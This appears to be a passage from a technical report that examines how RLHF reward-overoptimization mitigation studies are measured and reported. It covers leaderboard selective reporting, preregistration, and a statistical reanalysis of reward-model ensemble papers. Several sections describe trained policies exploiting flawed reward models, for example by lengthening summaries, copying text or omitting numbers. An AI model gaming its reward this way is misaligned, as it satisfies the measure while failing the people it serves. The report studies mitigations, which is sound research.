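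Stiennon and colleagues handled an imbalance of this kind well. They found that their supervised baselines had used 16-bit weights, while the reinforcement learning runs had used 32-bit weights, which gave slightly better results. They disclosed the mismatch in the paper and estimated that it put the baselines at a disadvantage equivalent to less than a 20% difference in model size.

#### Private testing on a leaderboard

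The clearest documented opportunity for selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected these comparisons from January to March 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies were testing several unreleased variants at once without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

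To see what a company could gain, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical models overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits that noise when it submits several variants and publishes the highest score. The intervals were roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The highest score among 27 identical models would therefore be about 21 points too high on average.

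Real variants differ in quality as well as luck, so the best score would exceed the average by more than luck alone would produce, and part of that excess would be a true improvement. The simulation doesn't establish how much. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

The number of private variants is documented, but the researchers never saw the variants' final scores, so they can only infer that companies used the variants to pick a favorable score. LMArena says that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more models. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

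The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Its policy, last updated on April 30, 2026, requires providers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will publish. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be evaluated again. This stops a company from advertising one variant's score and releasing another, but a company could still release the luckiest of several variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for a stronger rule, that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants.

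None of this evidence comes from studies of RLHF mitigations. Mathematics benchmarks and leaderboards are easier to check because the models are public and anyone can score them again, whereas mitigation studies often compare unreleased policies using a gold model that the team trained itself.

### The incentives

The cost of repeated runs is the best-documented pressure towards selective reporting. A team with the budget for five policy runs can run one configuration with five seeds, which mostly shows how uncertain the result is, or try five KL coefficients, which improves its chances of finding a good result.

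There is also first-hand evidence that developers have an incentive to seek high scores. Singh and colleagues, who develop models themselves, write that a project typically ends with several candidate models that are good at different things, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one is officially released. The evidence for a demand for surprising results is weaker. Chandak and colleagues examined seven papers that had each drawn between 50,000 and 500,000 views on the social network X, but they chose the papers partly for their popularity. Without a comparison group of obscure papers, it is unclear whether badly measured results attract more attention or badly measured baselines are common everywhere.

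The claim that there is little demand for null results is mostly conjecture in this field. Gelman and Carlin describe publication bias as a long-known problem that inflates published effects in other sciences, and there is no obvious reason for machine learning to be exempt. But researchers don't have to register a mitigation study before they start it, so nobody can count the ones that ended without a gain.

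A hypothetical calculation shows how much selective reporting could matter. Suppose that one in ten proposed mitigations gives a true gain of one standard error, the other nine do nothing, and only significant gains are published. Out of 1,000 studies, about 17 would report a true gain and 22 or 23 a false one, so 57% of the published gains would come from mitigations that do nothing. If every study had 80% power, the share would be 22%. The one-in-ten proportion is invented, but under any similar assumption a literature of small studies would contain a large share of false gains, even if every team were honest.

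When a new method loses to the baseline, its developers look for mistakes in their code and usually find some, but they have less reason to look when it wins. This is a plausible explanation for underrated baselines, though the published scores cannot confirm it.

### How well the remedies work

#### Checklists

The NeurIPS checklist began as one of three parts of a reproducibility program that the conference introduced in 2019. The other two were a policy on submitting code and a challenge in which other researchers tried to reproduce papers (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*).

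The statistical part of the checklist has grown, as Recht (2025) describes in *Standard error of what now*. In 2021 it was a single question about whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. By 2023 the question also covered statistical significance. Recht thinks the original question was reasonable, since it is worth knowing whether a result is stable, but he sees the expansion as an unwelcome spread of statistics into a field that had succeeded without it.

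A checklist is a limited safeguard against selective reporting. The NeurIPS wording reproduced in *Paper information checklist* lets authors answer "no" if they justify it, and one example of a proper justification is that error bars would take too much computation. A mitigation study with one run per arm can therefore comply fully. Reviewers can weigh that answer, but they don't know about runs that the authors left out. A team that publishes its best three runs out of ten can truthfully answer "yes" to a question about error bars.

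The poor results of the mathematics re-evaluation are not a fair test of checklists either, because several of the re-evaluated models, including DeepScaleR and Oat-Zero, appeared in blog posts that no conference had reviewed.

#### Preregistration

In a preregistered study, the team deposits a dated plan before it has any results. For a mitigation study, the plan would name the arms, the number of runs, the preference data, the judge, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the statistical test. The natural time to write it is after tuning and before the final seeds, so that the team can explore first. Preregistration takes almost no computation and covers nearly every choice in the table at the start of this section.

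Preregistration is routine in clinical trials but has not become standard in machine learning, so there is little evidence of how well it works there. A team could train its policies, look at the scores and then register the plan, because outsiders can't see when a run took place. Gelman and Carlin also point out that researchers cannot specify every useful analysis in advance, because finding unexpected patterns is an important part of data analysis. A registered plan still allows unplanned analyses, and lets readers tell them apart from the ones the team had committed to.

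A lighter version is a dated log of every experiment in the project. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge and colleagues, credits this proposal to Sculley and colleagues, who pointed out that other experimental sciences already keep such records. A log would show that a team had tried eight KL coefficients, even if its paper mentioned only one.

#### Tuning budgets

Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected validation score of the best of $k$ tuning trials, for different values of $k$. Readers can then compare two methods at the same budget, rather than one after 20 trials and the other after five. If the methods were equally good, tuning made no difference and the seed standard deviation were 2 points, the method with 20 trials would still score 1.4 points higher on average.

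The estimate of the expected best score depends on whether the same trial can be drawn twice. Suppose that five trials scored 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63%, and the team wants the expected best of two. There are ten pairs of different trials, and the average of their higher scores is 61.4%. The original estimator uses a simpler calculation that draws the two trials with replacement, which gives 61.1%. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimator is biased and tends to underestimate, and showed that it gives poor bootstrap confidence intervals. They derived an unbiased replacement.

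The bias is small compared with the benefit of stating the budget. But the method describes how good a configuration a researcher can expect to find, and the winning trial's score still depends partly on the luck of its seed. A mitigation study would need to report the budget for each arm and then compare the chosen configurations on new seeds.

#### Publishing null results

The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines for 2026 make some room for null results by listing "Negative Results" among the contribution types that authors can select. This helps because reviewers can no longer object to such a paper just because its method failed to beat the baseline. The category is too new to tell whether researchers will use it to report failed mitigations.

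Journals offer a second route because they review papers all year, so a team can wait for its last ten runs instead of submitting whatever has finished by a conference deadline. Journal papers have also become more visible at conferences. The journal track that NeurIPS (2026) announced includes 88 papers, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

However, a null result can be uninformative even when a venue is willing to publish it. If the measured difference in the six-run example had been exactly zero, a gain of up to 4.5 points would still have been possible. Ruling out a gain of 2 points would take about nine runs per arm, and with 16 per arm the interval would extend 1.4 points in each direction. A team that stops after three disappointing runs saves computation but has little to report.

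## Judging published mitigation studies

Counting studies can show whether most gains in mitigation papers come from single training runs. The table below covers five studies that combine several reward models. Four of them appear earlier in this report. The fifth, *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), attaches several heads to one shared model to save memory, instead of keeping several complete reward models.

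These five hand-picked papers are useful for following one idea from team to team, but they are not a systematic survey of the field. All five test the same family of mitigations, only one dates from 2025, and none dates from 2026.

| Study | Reward models trained | Policy runs per arm | Tasks | Error bars | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 5 per setting | 3 in the main PPO figure, 1 in the others | 1 | Standard deviation | Ensemble with a disagreement penalty wins 59–63% against single reward models (PPO) |
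| Eisenstein and colleagues | 25 per task and size | Not stated | 3 | None for RLHF; permutation tests for some win rates | 90.0% win rate with an ensemble, 85.3% with a single reward model (best-of-64) |
| Ramé and colleagues | 10 | Not stated | 1 | None for policies | Policy wins 79.4% against one trained with a single reward model |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 3 in the full ensemble; total not stated | 3 | 1 | Not stated | Three heads perform similarly to three full reward models; no figure given |
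| Wolf and colleagues | 4 per run, one for each round | 8 (4 in one arm) | 1 | Standard deviation, or standard error in one figure | No significant gain from averaging small reward models |

None of the five papers states that it used one run per arm throughout. Coste and colleagues used one run per arm in every PPO figure except the main one, because they had seen little variance between seeds. Two other papers do not give the number of policy runs and report a single curve or number for each arm. Between one and three of the five papers therefore rely largely on single runs, depending on how many runs those two used. Five papers are too few to show how common this is in the field.

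The number of policy runs also doesn't show whether a study retrained its reward-model ensemble. In each setting, Coste and colleagues trained one ensemble and repeated only the PPO stage. Wolf and colleagues reran the whole pipeline for every seed, including reward-model training, so their eight runs are independent.

Computing requirements do not fully explain the difference. One run by Wolf and colleagues took about 35 hours on a single GPU, plus 18 hours for scoring with the gold model, so eight runs of one configuration took about 424 GPU-hours. Coste and colleagues, whose policy was more than three times as large, used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score the responses for best-of-12,500 selection.

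### A large gain from few runs

A result can be convincing without many runs, as in Ramé and colleagues' study of weight averaging. They trained ten reward models on one summarization dataset, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint. They then ranked the models by accuracy on summaries unlike the training data and averaged the weights of the best six. They trained the baseline policy against the best single reward model, so both arms of the comparison benefited from the ranking.

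The judge was PaLM-L, a large Google model that had also labeled the training pairs. It preferred the policy trained with the averaged reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. This figure compares the checkpoint from step 3,500 of the run with weight averaging to the checkpoint from step 3,000 of the baseline run. The step 3,500 checkpoint had the highest win rate of any policy against the starting policy, 99.8%.

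The seed standard deviation was typically 3.4 points in the PPO experiments by Coste and colleagues. At that level, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the gain of 29.4 points over 50% is about six times that. Choosing the best of 20 independent results would add only about 6 points. Even then, the true seed standard deviation would have to be nearly twice as large for chance to be a reasonable explanation.

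Two other results make it unlikely that the baseline run just happened to collapse, which would be a more plausible explanation. The policy with weight averaging also beat a policy trained against the second-best single reward model, and weight averaging came out ahead again when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels and trained new reward models. The evidence for a large benefit in this set-up is therefore good, though the figure of 79.4% is probably somewhat too high because of the choice of checkpoint.

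The smaller comparisons in the same paper are less reliable. Averaging the weights of two reward models worked better than averaging their scores, but the curves have no error bars, so it is unclear whether they differ by more than two runs of the same method would. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline in quality but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four extra models were less accurate, but seed noise could also explain why the peak did not rise.

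### Ensembles in four successive studies

The four studies of reward model ensembles seem at first to contradict each other. The earliest reported a negative result, the second a strong positive one, and the third a partial benefit. The fourth found no significant gain from averaging in one setting and a larger benefit in another.

#### Gleave and Irving, 2022

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, studied ensembles whose members shared one body and differed in the final layer. They wanted to use the ensemble's uncertainty for active learning, which means choosing which comparisons people should label next. This works only if the members' predictions differ where the ensemble is wrong.

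Ahmed and colleagues report that, on summarization tasks, Gleave and Irving's ensemble was better calibrated (its stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely), but its uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model. Their result is a reason to doubt that such an ensemble's uncertainty can be used to detect its mistakes, but it does not directly show whether training a policy against an ensemble reduces overoptimization.

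#### Coste and colleagues, 2023

Coste and colleagues did test that, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters to label responses to 46,000 prompts. Their ensembles had five members, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R(x,y) = \bar{R}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(x,y) - \bar{R}(x,y)\big)^2.$$

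Under PPO, the last two rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, and performance fell considerably. The ensembles remained stable in a run extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

The simple mean did less well. With 7-million-parameter reward models, its policy won 50.8% of comparisons against single-reward-model policies, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the five baselines. The policy using the lowest score won 57.9%, and the one using the disagreement penalty won 59.0%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the policy using the mean won 56.2%, and the one using the disagreement penalty won 63.1%.

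The paper's most striking numbers are percentage improvements in the gold reward. In best-of-12,500 selection with noisy labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward by about 75% over single reward models, with a win rate of about 58%. Both numbers can be correct, but the percentage gain depends on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary, so the win rate is easier to compare with other studies.

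#### Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretrained model, as in the earlier studies, while each member of a pretraining ensemble came from a separate pretraining run. Separate pretraining makes the members more diverse but takes much more compute.

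They measured how often each method's selected response beat a response from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. These win rates look very different from those of Coste and colleagues, who compared the ensemble directly with single reward models. A rough conversion is possible with the model behind the reward model loss, in which the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two scores. If the ensemble beats the starting policy with probability $p_E$ and the single reward model does so with probability $p_S$, the ensemble should beat the single reward model with probability

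$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_E}{1-p_E} - \log\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}\right).$$

The log-odds of 90.0% and 85.3% are 2.20 and 1.76, so the result is $\sigma(0.44) \approx 61\%$. The table applies the formula to ensembles that average their members' scores. The last two columns are estimates.

| Task and reward model size | Single | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble | Fine-tuning ensemble against single | Pretraining ensemble against single |
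|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 52% | 54% |
| TL;DR, large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 53% | 60% |
| TL;DR, XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 54% | 61% |
| Helpfulness, base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 52% | 53% |
| Helpfulness, large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 52% | 55% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 54% | 56% |

These figures come from best-of-64 selection on TL;DR and best-of-32 on helpfulness. In all six rows, the fine-tuning ensemble beat the single reward model by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and the pretraining ensemble beat both.

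In RLHF, the benefit of reward model ensembles depended on the KL penalty. With XL reward models on TL;DR and the weakest penalty, the arm with a single reward model scored 1.73 on the larger reward model's scale. The six ensemble arms, which covered two kinds of ensemble with three combination rules each, scored between 2.17 and 2.43. Under the strongest penalty, all seven arms scored between −0.75 and −0.71. A strong penalty limits how far the policy can exploit a reward model, so the choice of reward model hardly matters.

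The ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization. With base-size reward models on TL;DR, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.46 to −1.78 with single reward models, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the averaged pretraining ensemble. All members of an ensemble also rewarded some of the same faults, so the ensemble could not penalize them through disagreement. Policies trained with an ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied passages twice as long from the post. In the task that rewarded factual consistency, they left out numbers.

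#### Wolf and colleagues, 2025

Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds of iterated RLHF. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts, and by the fourth round the ensemble contained four reward models trained on responses from different policies. For the smaller reward models, which started from a 70-million-parameter language model, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the latest reward model alone. Averaging the weights instead gave similar results.

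When the reward models started from a 160-million-parameter language model, the ensembles improved substantially. By the fourth round, the ensembles that used the mean or the lowest score came close to the best method, which trained one reward model on the preference data from all rounds. Some overoptimization remained under every method.

### Noise or design

Much of the disagreement about the size of the benefit arises because one paper reports percentage gains in reward and the other reports win rates against a weak reference. Converted to comparable win rates, the results are about 58% for Coste and colleagues' averaged ensembles of small reward models, with the best of 12,500 responses selected, and 52 to 54% for Eisenstein and colleagues' fine-tuning ensembles, with at most 64 responses to choose from. Selecting from more responses gives a reward model's errors more influence, so a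 larger benefit is expected at 12,500.

Seed noise also probably doesn't explain the gains in best-of-$n$ selection. Coste and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ results varied across single reward models with standard deviations of only 0.8 to 1.4 points. One gain of 2 points could be luck, but six gains in the same direction are less likely to be, even though the two tasks reuse the same pretrained models and so are not fully independent. Eisenstein and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of XL ensembles over single reward models, as judged by a separate language model. If the test permuted prompts, those p-values account for evaluation noise but not for the variation that would come from training a new ensemble.

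For RLHF, comparing the combination rules gives a rough check on noise. Under the weakest penalty, the six ensemble arms on TL;DR had a standard deviation of 0.11 and averaged 0.59 more than the single-reward-model arm. Some arms used the same reward models, so the true spread between independent ensembles is probably larger than 0.11, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the whole gap. The advantage of pretraining ensembles over fine-tuning ensembles is less certain in this setting, because it averaged only 0.15 with XL reward models, though it was 0.48 with large ones.

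Whether ensembles eliminate overoptimization seems to depend on the data and the judge. In the simulation by Coste and colleagues, any systematic preference of the gold model, such as one for long answers, counted as true quality. Human labels contain similar preferences, and all members of an ensemble learn them. A judge that did not learn from the same labels can detect the resulting harm. Eisenstein and colleagues measured more overoptimization with a prompted language model that had no access to the preference data than with the larger reward model trained on that data.

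The KL penalty probably also accounts for some of the difference. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues but a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a hundredth of the one that had eliminated overoptimization. They also trained for twice as many steps and used far less preference data for each round's reward model. Some overoptimization under these conditions is consistent with the earlier finding that ensembles without a KL penalty reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it.

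Noise could plausibly explain why no gain appeared at the smaller size. With eight runs per arm, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.5 seed standard deviations. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, the mean's advantage over single reward models was 0.2 standard deviations with the smallest reward models and 1.8 with the largest. Eight runs per arm would not detect an advantage near the low end. The two studies therefore do not conflict on this point, and Wolf and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one.

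#### Does the benefit grow with the reward model?

A significant gain at one size and none at another does not establish that size matters. That claim is about the difference between two gains, which involves four arms. With eight runs in each, its standard error is

$$s\sqrt{4/8} \approx 0.71\,s,$$

so the benefit at the two sizes would have to differ by about two seed standard deviations for a study to detect it with 80% power. Wolf and colleagues report no test of this difference.

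Other experiments give mixed support. In best-of-12,500 selection, the averaged ensemble's win rate rose from 57.7% with 7-million-parameter reward models to 72.3% with 1.3-billion-parameter ones, far more than the spread between single reward models. The converted win rates for Eisenstein and colleagues also tend to rise with size on both tasks, but their RLHF results show the opposite trend. On the helpfulness task, with a weak KL penalty of 0.025, the averaged pretraining ensemble scored 1.57 above the single reward model at base size, 0.78 at large and 0.23 at XL.

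A possible explanation is that an ensemble has two benefits. It can select better responses because averaging removes some of the members' individual errors, and it can prevent a policy from exploiting a poor reward model. The second benefit should matter most when the reward model is small and the penalty weak. This would not explain the improvement at the larger size in the iterated experiments. Those ensembles also differ from the others because their members learned from different data, so determining whether size or data explains the improvement would require a comparison that changes only one of them.

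### Four questions for a reader

These comparisons all came down to a few questions, which a reader can ask of any mitigation claim:

1. What did the team repeat: the evaluation, the policy training, or the reward models as well?
2. How large is the gain in seed standard deviations?
3. What did the team choose after seeing results, and did both arms get the same choices?
4. Has another group found the effect, preferably with different data?

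#### A strong claim

The claim by Coste and colleagues that an ensemble with a disagreement penalty beats single reward models under PPO does well on most of them. They trained one ensemble per setting, which would be weak evidence if there had been only one setting. But they report four: 44-million-parameter reward models with clean and with noisy labels, and two other sizes with noisy labels. The ensemble won 60.2, 63.0, 59.0 and 63.1% of comparisons. Each setting had newly trained reward models, so the four win rates can serve as four observations. Their mean is 61.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points and a 95% interval of

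$$61.3 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{2.05}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 58.1 \text{ to } 64.6\%.$$

The interval covers variation between ensembles as well as real differences between settings. All four settings used the same prompts, gold model and starting policy, so the interval does not account for changes in those.

Each gain over 50% is 2.4 to 4.2 times the standard deviation across the single-reward-model baselines, so detecting it does not require dozens of runs.

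Some selection did take place. In the main comparison, Coste and colleagues treated the methods equally by giving each the KL penalty with the best final performance. Only the ensemble had a disagreement coefficient to tune, but the lowest-score rule, which has no such coefficient, still won 57.9% with the smallest reward models. For the largest reward models, the reported win rate comes from runs of 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because these policies improved more slowly. The ensemble's advantage was clearer after the longer training. Excluding the largest reward models lowers the mean win rate only to 60.7% and widens the interval to 55.6–65.8%.

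Eisenstein and colleagues independently found that ensembles beat single reward models, using human labels, different models and a different judge. Wolf and colleagues' study is a less independent check because it shares an author (Robert Kirk), a gold model and prompts with the original study. The more specific finding that a disagreement penalty works better than the mean has not held up as well. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between combination rules, and the mean was usually the best or close to it in best-of-$n$ selection.

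#### A weak claim

Ahmed and colleagues claim that one reward model with three heads performs about as well as three complete reward models. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies, used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and took the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They ran each method with three seeds but do not say whether a new seed also meant new reward models.

The claim is that two methods perform alike, so there is no gain to divide by the seed standard deviation. The relevant quantity is the size of the difference the study could have missed. With three runs per arm, the 95% interval for the difference extends 2.3 seed standard deviations either way, or 7.7 points of win rate if the standard deviation is 3.4. The full ensembles of Coste and colleagues gained 9 to 13 points over single reward models. The three-headed model could lose more than half of that gain and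 still look similar to a full ensemble in three runs.

The comparison also did not cleanly favor either method. Members of the full ensemble trained for three epochs and the three-headed model for one, so the two methods differed in training as well as architecture. Ahmed and colleagues say they chose three members because earlier work had found no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues, whom they cite for this, report a noticeable gap between three and four members and little difference between four and five. A three-member ensemble may therefore be easier to match than a larger one.

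None of the other four studies in the table tests the claim. Gleave and Irving's older result is a reason for caution, because their ensembles also shared one body and detected their own errors poorly. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the more open-ended questions in their dataset explain the difference. They could check this by running both kinds of ensemble on summarization.

The same nine runs better support another of the paper's results. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell, but the three-headed model largely avoided this decline. Three runs per arm can be enough to see a large difference in the shape of the curves. To have an 80% chance of showing that the three-headed model comes within 5 points of a full ensemble, a study would need about 11 runs per arm, assuming the two are truly equal and the seed standard deviation is 3.4 points.
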